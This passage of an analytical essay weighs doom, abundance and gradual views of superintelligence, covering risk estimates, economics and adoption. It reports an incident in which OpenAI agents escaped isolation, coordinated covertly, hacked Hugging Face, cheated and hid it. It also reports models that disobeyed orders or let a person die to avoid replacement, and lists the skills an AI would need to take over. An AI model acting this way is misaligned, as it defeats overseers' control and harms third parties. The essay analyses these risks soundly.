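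Pinker also finds it implausible that an AI smart enough to take over the world would misunderstand its instructions. But the AI in this argument understands its instructions and pursues something else, much as a biologist can understand evolution and still use contraception.

Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador make a related objection in *Don't Fear the Terminator* (2019). They argue that animals have a survival drive because they evolved one, and that machines will have one only if people build it in. Anthropic published evidence against this in June 2025. Its researchers placed AI models in fictional companies that planned to replace them, and some models disobeyed direct orders, broke the law or let a person die to avoid being replaced. The researchers had built the scenarios to leave few other options, and the models may have been imitating characters from human writing.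 The results are therefore weak evidence of how often this would happen in practice, but they show that the behaviour can appear without anyone designing it.

LeCun also argues that engineers can build AI to pursue only objectives they have specified, inside guardrails it cannot remove. Nobody has yet built such a system at the level of the leading models, and LeCun considers large language models a dead end. Yudkowsky and Soares make their claim about systems built with something like present methods, so a reader could accept both their claim and LeCun's case for a different design. But Yudkowsky and Soares would still disagree with him about whether anyone can write objectives that stay safe when a superintelligence pursues them.

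I think the harder objection is about how far an AI's goals would reach.

An AI with only short-term goals, such as finishing a task by Friday, may have no use for vast resources. An AI that cared about people even slightly could also leave them alive by giving up a tiny share of the resources available to it. Christiano has made this second argument, which helps explain why he has given lower estimates for extinction than for a ruined future. The usual reply is that companies have strong commercial reasons to build agents with long-term goals, and that an AI might care about people in a distorted way that they would not want. Neither side has much evidence. The premise seems to be a stronger reason to expect people to lose control than to expect all of them to die.

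### Could people stop it?

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that we can predict that a superintelligence would defeat humanity without knowing how, just as a beginner at chess can expect to lose to a grandmaster without being able to predict the grandmaster's moves. Their book includes a takeover story, but the argument does not depend on it. They also see no reason for AI to stop at the human level. Bensinger and colleagues note that in the board game Go, AI passed that level within a year.

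Go has fixed rules, and a program can play itself millions of times. An AI cannot practise taking over a country in that way, so success at games is only modest evidence. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, makes the premise more concrete by asking which skills an AI would need to kill everyone. *Media Monitor* (2026) lists his four:

- hacking, to take over computers and move between them;
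- persuasion, to get people to act for it;
- concealing its thoughts from people;
- planning and coordination among many agents.

Irving thinks these are very close to skills that companies train for on purpose. Researchers can measure each one in existing models, but judging how much of each would be enough is much harder.

The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* found today's systems incapable of causing humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI also depends on people to run power stations and chip factories, so an AI that killed everyone before it could run them itself would soon shut down too. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus tells readers not to worry about extinction by 2030, though he thinks AI is already causing harm and poses many real risks.

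A superintelligence could get round the physical obstacles by behaving well and making itself useful until people had built the robots and factories it needed. This is a good answer to the claim that those obstacles would protect humanity permanently, but it is weaker support for any particular date of catastrophe. Someone who accepts the whole argument could still think that extinction by 2030 is very unlikely.

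### The OpenAI agents incident of July 2026

The most important new evidence on both training and control comes from an accident at OpenAI. The company was running thousands of AI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, supposedly isolated from the internet and from each other. The agents found a way to communicate, set up an unauthorised message board, and used it to coordinate a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. The attack lasted several days, and OpenAI realised only afterwards that its own agents were responsible. Some of the agents' assigned tasks were impossible without cheating, and some agents tried to hide that they had cheated.

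METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is the main outside account. Its three investigators, two from METR and one a contractor for Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). *The Hugging Face Incident*, an unsigned explainer, gives these counts from the agents' transcripts:

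| Agents | Number |
|---|---|
| With some known involvement | 1,206 |
| Showing evidence of taking part in the attack | about 700 |
| Asking themselves whether to join the attack, or other cheating or hacking | at least 20 |
| Asking themselves whether to warn humans | 3 known cases |
| Attempting to warn humans | none that METR could find |

METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the evaluation was scored, more than to steal the answers.

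OpenAI wanted agents that would work on their exercises in isolation, but hundreds of them attacked another company to find out about their grades. This is fairly strong evidence that training can produce goals that developers did not intend. It is close to the failure Christiano describes, in which an agent learns to pursue whatever was correlated with reward.

The setting somewhat weakens the evidence. These agents were taking a hacking test, so they may have treated any computer they could reach as a fair target, and the impossible tasks gave them a reason to cheat. The incident also does not show that the agents had goals that outlasted their tasks or wished anyone harm. Yudkowsky and Soares expect training to produce strange goals that nobody could have predicted, whereas researchers had warned for years that AI might try to maximize its score. Better grading might prevent some of that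 behavior.

The evidence on control is mixed. Isolation failed, and OpenAI did not recognise in time that the attack came from its own systems. None of the more than a thousand agents gave a warning, which counts against plans that rely on AI systems to watch one another. However, the agents shared a message board and presumably much of their training, so the 700 that took part did not make 700 independent decisions. If a few early agents treated the attack as normal, the rest may have followed.

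People did regain control. They identified the agents, read their reasoning and worked out what had happened, and OpenAI paused parts of its development of new models, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports. A superintelligence might leave no readable record, or might act only when nobody could respond. The incident cannot show whether that would happen, but it does show that one of the leading companies could not reliably contain AI much weaker than the kind Yudkowsky and Soares worry about. That is a reason to doubt that its methods would work on a stronger system.

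### Would there be a second try?

People usually make technology safe by learning from its failures, as when engineers investigate a plane crash and change the next plane. Yudkowsky and Soares think this will not work for superintelligence because developers can test their methods only on AI that is too weak to take over, and then have to rely on them for AI that is strong enough to do so. If the methods fail at that point, nobody will be able to fix them. The book compares this to launching a space probe, which engineers can test thoroughly on the ground and still lose because of a fault they can no longer reach.

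The counterargument is that when weaker systems fail, developers can correct the problem. If ability rises in small steps, the first AI that could take over will be only slightly more capable than one that people have already tested, and methods that worked on the earlier system will probably work on the later one. Developers can also use AI they have reason to trust to check the next model. On this account, the Hugging Face attack was a useful failure because it happened early, did limited damage, and gave developers detailed records of what went wrong.

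There are two main replies. The first is that an AI that cannot yet hide its bad behaviour is easy to correct, but training against the behaviour people can see may leave the behaviour they cannot see. The second is that a small increase in ability could bring a large change in what an AI does, if it behaves well only while it expects to lose a conflict. Similarly, an official planning a coup would act loyal until the chance of success was high enough, rather than become slightly disloyal as it rose from 40% to 50%. AI would behave like this only if it had goals that lasted long enough to make waiting worthwhile, and the July incident did not establish that it does.

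The other reply is that there may be too little time to correct mistakes. Christiano thinks that within six months of fully automating AI research, developers could make more algorithmic progress than they have since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, appeared nearly a decade ago. Even if each step were small, people might have only days to learn from one failure before the next model arrived. Correcting AI as it improves is therefore much more likely to work if progress is slow, or if developers are willing to stop when something goes wrong.

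### Near-certainty and even odds

People who hold the doom view differ a great deal in how sure they are. Yudkowsky's probability of catastrophe is above 95%, and Roman Yampolskiy, an AI safety researcher, has given 99.99%. Irving's is about 50%. These numbers look far apart, but fairly small differences over each premise are enough to produce them. Suppose someone gives every premise the same probability, assuming in each case that the earlier ones are true. The probability that all four are true is then that number multiplied by itself four times:

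| Probability of each premise | Probability that all four are true |
|---|---|
| 99% | 96% |
| 84% | 50% |
| 56% | 10% |

A person can reach Yudkowsky's level of confidence by this route only if they are almost certain of every step. That certainty is hard to justify when it is still unclear how far an AI's goals would reach and whether developers could correct it in time. Yudkowsky has long objected to this kind of calculation, arguing that people who split an argument into stages tend to underestimate how strongly one stage supports the next. His objection has some merit, because if researchers understand AI too poorly to give it the right goals, they probably also understand it too poorly to notice that its goals are wrong.

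In October 2026, *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50%. Irving thinks that what people do over the next two to ten years will decide the outcome, but he does not predict that the deaths would happen in that period. His figure includes the possibility that nobody builds such AI, so his probability of extinction if somebody does must be at least as high. That puts him within the doom view, but only narrowly.

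Irving's reasoning is quite different from Yudkowsky's. He says his 50% estimate is not precise, and uses it to express his view that several fundamental debates about AI are unresolved and will probably stay that way until it is too late to change course. But uncertainty alone does not lead to 50%, because someone who had no idea about any of the four premises, and gave each a 50% chance, would end up at about 6%. Irving's estimate therefore has to rest on a judgment that the dangerous answers are fairly likely. He still reaches a similar conclusion about policy to Yudkowsky and Soares. Irving wants a pause in AI development, and Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop work that could lead to superintelligence, as The Spectator reports.

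### What Coxon, Hubinger and Christiano said

Three statements in September 2026 brought this argument to a much larger audience. On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in seven posts. He had spent about three years at OpenAI and Anthropic, mostly at OpenAI, working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that they were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence and gambling with our lives". He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that the next year or two were widely seen as "crunch time for humanity".

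Coxon thought the companies' safety work was inadequate, though he did not call it fake, given the pressure on the researchers, who carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). paddo (2026), in *I Agree With Jacob*, quotes him as saying that a solution might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities. Coxon did not work on alignment, so his statement is most useful as evidence of what people inside the companies believe.

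Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, confirmed much of it, replying that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". He put the probability at more than 10% within the next decade. He believed that Anthropic was trying its best, but said that it did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to". Maxwell (2026) reports in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’* that Hubinger considers the risk from current models low and is worried about future systems. He gave no upper limit for his estimate, but a figure only a little above 10% would fit the either-way view better than the doom view.

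Christiano made his statement on September 9, when he joined the board of OpenAI's non-profit. He estimated the risk of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. Together, these figures imply a risk of about 6% in each of the second and third years. He described his estimates as subjective beliefs that show roughly how big he thinks the problem is, and said he had no model that could produce precise ones.

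Christiano also wrote that he expects people to lose control of superintelligence permanently if they build it without more robust alignment, and that "most people could die" as a result. This is close to the central claim of the doom view. His overall figures are much lower because they also account for the possibility that superintelligence may not arrive within three years, and that developers may improve their methods or slow down first.

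By November Christiano was more worried about the short term. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that the risk of AI taking over or disempowering humanity within a year was more like 10% than 1%, and significantly more than 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. He put the chance of superintelligence within a year at about one in three if they did not slow down. If nearly all of the first-year risk comes from superintelligence, his estimates imply that superintelligence built at full speed has well over a 30% chance of ending in takeover. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's position as a 50% chance of disaster if developers go as fast as they can.

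### Where Hinton and Bengio stand

The estimates of Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with LeCun, do not support their frequent inclusion in lists of people who expect doom. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reports Hinton's estimate in September 2026 as a 10–20% chance that AI causes human extinction, with no period given. *What Are the Odds?* (2026), a January newsletter, gives the period as 30 years, as Hinton did when he spoke to the BBC in December 2024. He has sometimes given higher figures. Bensinger and colleagues quote him in April 2024 as putting the existential threat above 50%, and he has said that he gives the lower figure to allow for colleagues who worry less. He has also called all such estimates a "wild guess".

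Bengio's best-known estimate dates from July 2023, when he told ABC News in Australia that he saw about a 20% chance of a catastrophic outcome. He started from a 50% chance of human-level AI within a decade, then considered how likely it was that the AI itself, or people using it, would act against humanity and that defences would fail. The figure therefore includes deliberate misuse, and it also covers disasters short of extinction. More recently he has put less weight on the exact number, and in October 2025 he told *The Wall Street Journal* that even a 1% chance of extinction would be unacceptable.

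| Person | Date | Outcome | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Irving | October 2026 | Everyone dies because of AI | None given | About 50% |
| Hubinger | September 2026 | AI kills all humans | 10 years | More than 10% |
| Christiano | September 2026 | Catastrophic, irreversible loss of control | 1 year; 3 years | 4%; 15% |
| Christiano | November 2026 | AI takes over or disempowers humanity | 1 year | Nearer 10% than 1% |
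| Hinton | Reported September 2026 | Human extinction | 30 years, in earlier statements | 10–20% |
| Bengio | July 2023 | Catastrophe, including through misuse | Human-level AI within 10 years | About 20% |

On these figures, both men belong with the either-way view, because they think catastrophe is a serious possibility but that people will more likely avoid it. Bengio's work also fits this view. In 2025 he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to develop AI that has no goals of its own. But his criticism of how companies train agents is close to Yudkowsky and Soares's.

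### Doubts about the numbers and the motives

Some critics think nobody should publish such percentages. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objects that when a senior researcher says 10%, most people assume it is an expert estimate, but nobody has observed an extinction caused by AI and no field has a record of predicting one. He is right that these numbers are nothing like an engineer's failure rate for an aircraft part. But "unlikely" and "a serious risk" mean different things to different people, so dropping the percentages would hide how much the speakers disagree.

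Others question the motives behind the warnings. The science writer Philip Ball, in *We’re all going to die, but not from AI*, regards extinction as a story that the AI industry has imposed. The story might benefit a company by making its product sound powerful, or by encouraging strict rules that could shut out smaller rivals. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that experts with no ties to big AI companies are just as concerned, and that the company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies to promote. The charge is especially weak against Yudkowsky and Soares, who sell no AI and want governments to ban the work that could produce superintelligence. Commercial motives may still affect which warnings a company repeats and which rules it supports.

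## The view that superintelligence will bring abundance

Several company leaders who warn about superintelligence also expect it to do enormous good, and they have written most of the best-known accounts of how. They argue that science and production advance slowly mainly because intelligence is scarce, and that AI will make it plentiful. They expect the gains to spread to nearly everyone and believe people can manage the risks along the way.

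### Promises and dates

The most detailed account is Amodei's October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines "powerful AI" that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, can work alone for weeks, and runs as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He thought it could arrive as early as 2026 and guessed that it would then fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine into 5 to 10 years, which he calls the "compressed 21st century". By the end of that period, medicine might prevent or treat nearly all natural infectious diseases, reduce cancer deaths by 95% or more, cure most mental illness and double the human lifespan to about 150 years.

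Amodei is less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" is economic growth of 20% a year in the developing world, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa up to China's current income per person in 5 to 10 years. At that rate, his starting figure of about $2,000 per person would grow to about $5,000 after five years and $12,400 after ten, so reaching China's current level would take nearly the full ten years.

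In *The Gentle Singularity*, published in June 2025, Sam Altman expected AI that could work out new insights in 2026, robots that could do tasks in the real world in 2027, and "wildly abundant" intelligence and energy in the 2030s. He thought people might begin to colonise space around 2035 but would still love their families and swim in lakes.

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind and shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for predicting protein structures with AI, has a slower timetable. *Google's Nobel-winning AI leader sees a 'renaissance' ahead* (Lichtenberg, 2026) quotes him as expecting a "new golden era of discovery" in 10 to 15 years. He hopes people will be living in a world of "radical abundance" by 2050, he says in a published conversation, *AI as the Ultimate Tool for Science* (Hassabis and Manyika, 2026). McDowell (2026) reports that he told an audience at Stanford that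 AGI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution, ten times faster, which taken literally means a hundred times the rate of change.

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, predicts the largest gains in living standards. He expects work to become optional within 10 to 20 years (Fortune, January 2026) and thinks money will eventually stop mattering. In June he predicted that AI and robots would make so much that they would "run out of things to do for humans" (Fortune, 2026). Until then, he wants the US government to pay everyone a "universal high income".

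Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, has the shortest timeline. In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, published in August 2026, he expects people to be using superintelligence within the next few years. Everyone would have a personal agent working around the clock on their health, finances and hobbies, and he predicts more jobs over time.

In two 2023 essays, *Why AI Will Save the World* and *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen argues for accelerationism, the view that people should develop technology as fast as they can. He calls AI a universal problem solver and says that slowing its development would cause deaths that AI could have prevented. He doesn't give a timeline.

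### How much intelligence limits science

Amodei thinks that intelligence cannot remove every delay. He asks about the "marginal returns to intelligence", meaning how much being smarter helps with a task when other things it requires are scarce. An air force that has run out of planes, for example, gains nothing by hiring more pilots. He thinks science is also limited by a lack of data, the time that cells and animals take to grow, and people's reluctance to change their laws and habits. Some systems are also too chaotic for anyone to predict.

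Amodei still expects AI to speed up biology greatly, because he thinks more than half of the field's progress comes from major discoveries, which happen about once a year. Most of these discoveries are tools, such as new kinds of microscope or the gene editor CRISPR. The same few researchers often make several of them, which suggests that skill matters more than luck or long experiments. Many could also have come earlier. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes. Amodei therefore guesses that a large supply of brilliant researchers could raise the rate of discovery at least tenfold.

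The CRISPR example only partly supports him. Researchers noticed the repeated stretches of DNA in 1987, but no experiment showed that they belonged to a bacterial immune system until 2007, and gene editing followed about five years later. Part of the delay came from a failure to make connections, which more intelligence could have fixed. But biologists also lacked the sequenced genomes they needed to work out what the repeats were for, and a brilliant AI in 1990 would have lacked them too.

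### The slowest step

Speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop, eight for research and two for clinical trials. If AI makes the research ten times faster, it takes 0.8 years, but the trials still take two. The total falls to 2.8 years, so the whole process is only about 3.6 times faster.

The general formula, which computer scientists call Amdahl's law, is:

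overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − p) + p/s)

Here p is the share of the original time spent on work that AI can speed up, and s is how many times faster AI makes that work.

| Share of the time that AI speeds up | That share is 10 times faster | 100 times faster | Instant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2 times | 2 times |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 4.8 times | 5 times |
| 95% | 6.9 times | 16.8 times | 20 times |

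The slowest steps in a process soon limit progress more than intelligence does. Hassabis told Fortune that simulation could make drug discovery "1,000 times more efficient", but if trials made up a fifth of the original development time and did not get faster, the whole process would still be less than five times faster. Trials and regulatory review often take half the time or more, so today's process is closer to the top row of the table.

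Fitting a century of medical progress into ten years, as Amodei envisions, requires a tenfold speed-up, so the steps that AI cannot hurry must take less than ten years in total. He thinks clinical trials could become much shorter. Many are slow because the drugs barely work, and measuring a small benefit takes a large study. Testing a drug with twice the effect takes only about a quarter as many patients. Regulators approved the first COVID-19 vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks a very effective drug might take about a year from start to finish.

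He also answers that AI could develop many drugs at once. Amdahl's law gives the time for one drug, but if AI had hundreds in development, the number of new drugs each year could rise far more than 3.6 times, even if each one still took nearly three years. This works less well when each experiment depends on the result of the last, which is why Amodei is very sceptical that AI could achieve a century of progress in a single year. There might also be too few hospitals and trial volunteers.

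These are good answers for infections and for cancers where doctors can quickly see whether a treatment works, but they are much weaker for ageing. Amodei admits that even if researchers had doubled the human lifespan within his 5 to 10 years, people might not know it yet. The most direct proof, a person born in 1990 reaching 150, could not come before 2140. He hopes researchers will find reliable biological markers of ageing, which would let them test treatments much sooner.

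### Cheap intelligence and the economy

Altman expects the cost of intelligence to fall towards the cost of electricity as machines take over the building of data centres, and he promises "intelligence too cheap to meter". Zuckerberg says the supply of computing power will always be finite, and plans to auction it to people who want more than Meta's free service provides. Both could be right. A given amount of thinking can become very cheap while people find uses for all the computing power they can get, in which case the best AI would still go to whoever could pay for it.

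Cheap intelligence has not changed the economy much so far. Imas, Koh and Legg (2026) argue in *The Economics of Intelligence* that this is partly because benchmarks test AI agents working alone, whereas companies depend on many people working together. Imas, who directs research on the economics of AGI at Google DeepMind, expects the largest visible changes only once agents coordinate well, and he thinks AI will affect wages before employment. If he is right, the lack of much change in today's economic statistics is weak evidence against a later transformation, and higher benchmark scores do little to show that one is about to start.

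### What economists expect

The best evidence on what economists think is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago. Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed 69 economists, 52 people who work at AI companies or on AI policy, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public between October 2025 and February 2026. The survey took eight hours on average. Participants forecast the US economy as they expected it to turn out, and then again assuming slow, moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030.

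The rapid scenario is close to superintelligence. AI beats people at most cognitive and physical tasks, does years of research in months or days, and writes prize-winning books. Robots can help in any home or factory. The scenario requires all of this to be as cheap and reliable as human work by 2030, although businesses may not have adopted it yet. The economists gave this scenario a 14% chance on average.

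| Group | Annual growth, own forecast, 2025–29 | Own forecast, 2045–49 | If AI progress is rapid, 2025–29 | If rapid, 2045–49 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.0% | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 2.5% | 3.7% | 4.0% |
| General public | 2.4% | 2.8% | 3.5% | 4.5% |

In the rapid scenario, the expert groups together forecast growth of around 4% a year. They expect the labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. AI accounts for about half of that fall, or roughly 10 million lost jobs. These changes are big, but US growth was about this fast after the Second World War, and participation was this low before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

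Karger and colleagues also found that the experts' disagreement about the long run was mostly about what very capable AI would do to the economy, rather than how soon it would arrive. Two people who both expect superintelligence in 2029 could therefore still disagree about whether it would make most people rich.

The survey has some weaknesses. Only about 3% of the experts the researchers contacted completed it, and just two of the 69 economists came from the group the researchers had picked for being well known. It also ended before most of this year's evidence that AI progress is accelerating. That evidence should raise the chance of the rapid scenario, but it gives little indication of how fast the economy would grow in that scenario.

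### The case for explosive growth

Some economic models give far higher numbers. In an ordinary economy, doubling the machines without doubling the workers produces less than twice as much, because somebody has to run the machines. If AI and robots can do the workers' jobs, that limit disappears. The economy can spend part of its output on more robots, which then produce more output. Altman describes a version of this in which the first million humanoid robots run the mines, trucks and factories that make the next ones. If their number doubled every year, there would be about a billion after ten years.

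Karger and colleagues summarise the main papers. Philip Trammell, one of their co-authors, and Anton Korinek reviewed models in which AI automates research as well as production. In some of these models, the growth rate itself keeps rising. Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu put the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 50% if someone develops AI that can broadly replace human labour. Even these advocates are much more cautious than Musk, who expects work to be optional by the 2040s.

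At the other extreme, Daron Acemoglu estimates that AI will add only about 0.07 percentage points a year to productivity growth. But his estimate is for the AI he thinks companies can realistically adopt in the near term, so it is not much use as a forecast of what superintelligence would do.

A more general objection is that the slowest-step problem applies to whole economies. Suppose people spend half their money on things AI makes ten times cheaper and half on things it cannot make any cheaper, and want to keep buying the two in the same proportions. They could afford about 1.8 times as much of everything. If that took 20 years, it would add about three percentage points to annual growth, which would be remarkable but not explosive. Nearly all their spending would then go on the things AI had not made cheaper. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease, and it helps explain why a haircut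 costs more than it used to even though barbers are hardly any faster.

Believers in explosive growth reply that superintelligence with good robots could provide almost everything except land, things that people specifically want from other people, and whatever the law reserves for humans. If these exceptions make up 5% of spending, the economy could become up to 20 times larger before they limited further growth. Nobody knows the right percentage, and past technologies offer little guidance because they all left plenty of work that only people could do.

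Growth is also an imperfect measure of abundance. A cheap cure for a disease might lower measured output, because hospitals would no longer sell years of expensive treatment. Amodei's predictions about health could therefore come true in an economy that grew by 4% a year. Musk's predictions could not, because after 20 years that economy would be only 2.2 times as large, and more than half of adults would still be working or looking for work.

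### Who gets the gains

Even explosive growth might leave many people poor. Most people live on their wages, and AI that can do their work more cheaply will push those wages down. Karger and colleagues describe a model by Korinek in which productivity grows by more than 18% a year while wages collapse, unless governments redistribute the gains. The economists they surveyed expected the richest tenth of households to hold 80% of all wealth by 2050 if AI progress is rapid.

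The optimists' best reply is that new technology becomes affordable. Andreessen argues that the owner of a new technology earns the most by selling it to as many people as possible. Amodei points out that mobile phones were once only for the rich, but most people now have similar ones. He hopes people in rich countries will have access to new treatments, and thinks perhaps half of the health benefits could reach even the poorest countries within 5 to 10 years. He considers unequal wealth a separate and harder problem. A free AI doctor would greatly help someone who had lost their job, but that person would still need an income to pay rent.

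Zuckerberg thinks there will be plenty of jobs. He argues that because computing power is finite, people will use it for their most valuable inventions instead of for automating work that humans already do. This relies on comparative advantage, the idea that even if AI is better than people at everything, it makes sense for people to do the jobs where AI's advantage is smallest. But comparative advantage doesn't guarantee that those jobs will pay well. If an AI can do a day's bookkeeping for $5, nobody will pay a human bookkeeper much more than $5 a day. Wages stay high only if AI is expensive to use, and the abundance argument depends on AI being cheap. Amodei accepts that comparative advantage will protect workers for a while, but he expects AI eventually to become too cheap and effective for that protection to last.

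The remaining option is redistribution, which Musk would carry out through federal payments. According to Semafor's *Elon Musk wants to give everyone "universal high income"*, he expects AI and robots to produce so many goods that everyone can afford to live well. He suggested a universal high income at a conference in 2024 but did not explain how it would work. Some goods would also stay scarce however much robots produce, such as the penthouses that Semafor jokes everybody would live in. PC Gamer reports that Hassabis called fair distribution "more of a political question". He is right, and so abundance for everyone depends on political decisions as well as on the technology.

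Economists have begun to compare the policy options. Jacobs and Imas (2026), in *Economic Policy for AGI*, evaluate eleven policies, and a research paper with the same title covers 24. The research paper favours a negative income tax, under which the government tops up the income of anyone who earns less than a set amount. Its ratings come from an automated system of AI agents, so they are more useful for organising the choices than as evidence of what would work. In the Chicago Fed survey, 72% of economists supported retraining workers for an economy with AI, but only 37% supported a universal basic income. Retraining makes sense if AI progress is moderate, but it would not help much if AI could also do the new jobs.

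Governments would also need the power and the will to tax whoever owned the AI. Amodei sees no strong reason to think that AI will favour democracy or peace, and worries that it will make propaganda and surveillance more effective. If governments and companies no longer need people's work, people lose some of their bargaining power.

### Managing the risks

Most of these writers assume, without arguing for it, that people will keep superintelligence under control. Amodei says openly that he is describing what could happen "if everything goes right", and that the risks are the only thing standing in the way. Altman names solving alignment as the first step and wide access to superintelligence as the second, but does not explain how to solve alignment. Mowshowitz, in *The Dream of a Gentle Singularity*, objects that Altman is trying to convince readers that everything will be fine, when by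 default it will not be. Both Altman and Amodei supported slower AI development in 2026, so neither now seems to think that the good outcome will happen by itself.

Hassabis hopes developers will bring AGI into the world safely, and wants "smart regulation" because he fears a race to the bottom between companies. Musk once put the chance of a good outcome at 80%, and said that "all bets are off" if the outcome is bad, according to Fox Business' *Musk predicts AI will create 'universal high income'*.

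Andreessen and Zuckerberg do defend the premise. Andreessen argues that AI is not alive and has no goals, so it makes no sense to fear that it will decide to kill people. But an AI does not have to be alive to resist being switched off, if staying on helps it finish a task. Nor does it have to be alive to take part in an attack, as roughly 700 OpenAI agents did in the July attack on Hugging Face.

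Zuckerberg thinks that no single superintelligence could be good for everyone, because people want different things, and that safety comes from a balance of power. He argues that if only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, that person would win cases they deserved to lose, but that courts would be fairer than they are now if everyone had one. He also expects widely available AI to make computer systems safer, because defenders will use it to find and fix weaknesses. He wants governments to have early access to new models so that they can protect critical systems.

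This is a reasonable answer to the fear that one company or government will take control, but it is weaker against some other dangers. Biological attacks are harder to defend against because the defender has to protect everybody, while the attacker needs to succeed only once. Zuckerberg acknowledges that few precedents show how likely such attacks are, and he would control dangerous materials more than knowledge. AI agents may also fail to check one another, as they did in the July attack, when none is known to have tried to warn a human. Zuckerberg's essay came out days after a Meta model hacked another company, as Chan and Ortutay (2026) report in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*.

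He also argues that if billions of people use and scrutinise personal agents, developers must already have solved the problem of aligning them with their users. Social media feeds are a good counterexample. Altman describes them in his essay as misaligned AI, because they are very good at keeping people scrolling at the expense of what those people want in the long run. Billions of people still use them, many on Meta's own apps.

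Zuckerberg recognises that recursive self-improvement is the hardest case for a balance of power. He writes that a self-improving AI might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence out of the same computing power. A system with 1% of the world's computing power would then slightly outmatch everyone else combined. He proposes that companies devote a large majority of their computing power to people's own goals, but by his figure even 99% would not be enough unless everyone else's AI became more efficient too. He expects competitors to copy most innovations within months. Yet he also calls a two-month lead "incredibly valuable", and two months could be a very long time if AI were improving itself at the speed he describes.

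## The view that AI will change the world gradually

The doom and abundance views both usually assume that superintelligence is close. The best-known case against that assumption is *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argue that AI is a tool that people can and should keep under control, and that its effects will take decades to unfold, as those of electricity did. Calling AI normal does not mean it is unimportant, since they also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies. They offer their view as a description of today's AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat AI. The prediction is their median outcome, but they give no probabilities, and they do not claim that AI will stop improving after the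 period it covers.

### From a new method to a changed workplace

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a more capable AI model changes the economy only after several further steps, each with its own speed. Narayanan gives an example of each step in *AI as Normal Technology*, slides for a World Bank conference.

| Stage | Example | What slows it down |
|---|---|---|
| Invention of new methods | Large language models | Researchers crowd around popular ideas, and some knowledge requires real-world experiments |
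| Innovation, which turns methods into products | An AI code editor | A capable model is not yet a reliable product |
| Early adoption | Individuals making simple apps with AI | People need time to learn new tools and change their habits |
| Adaptation | Software tailored to each person | Organisations and laws have to change, often together |

Electricity went through similar stages. Factory owners who replaced a steam engine with an electric motor gained little. The large gains came decades later, after owners rearranged whole factories around production lines. Some institutions take even longer to adapt. Air traffic control, for example, still uses mid-twentieth-century technology despite the enormous cost of not modernising.

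Most of these delays come after a technology leaves the laboratory, so the argument does not depend on AI progress stalling. Narayanan and Kapoor made this point in September 2025, in a guide to the essay published in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology. Interest in the essay had surged after OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many people. The two told new readers not to base their view of the argument on one weak model, or on a breakthrough if one came the next day.

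### How fast AI is spreading

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread most slowly where mistakes can do serious harm. They had earlier collected about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which defendants would reoffend. Most still relied on simple, decades-old statistical methods, largely because it is hard to foresee how a complicated model will behave. One hospital tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, did well in its maker's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in practice.

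Scott Alexander replied on behalf of the *AI 2027* team in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), published by the AI Futures Project. He thinks the boldest users set the pace of adoption, rather than the most careful institutions. A hospital has to buy a sepsis tool and train its staff to use it, but a doctor can just open a chatbot. He cites one study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, and another in which the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

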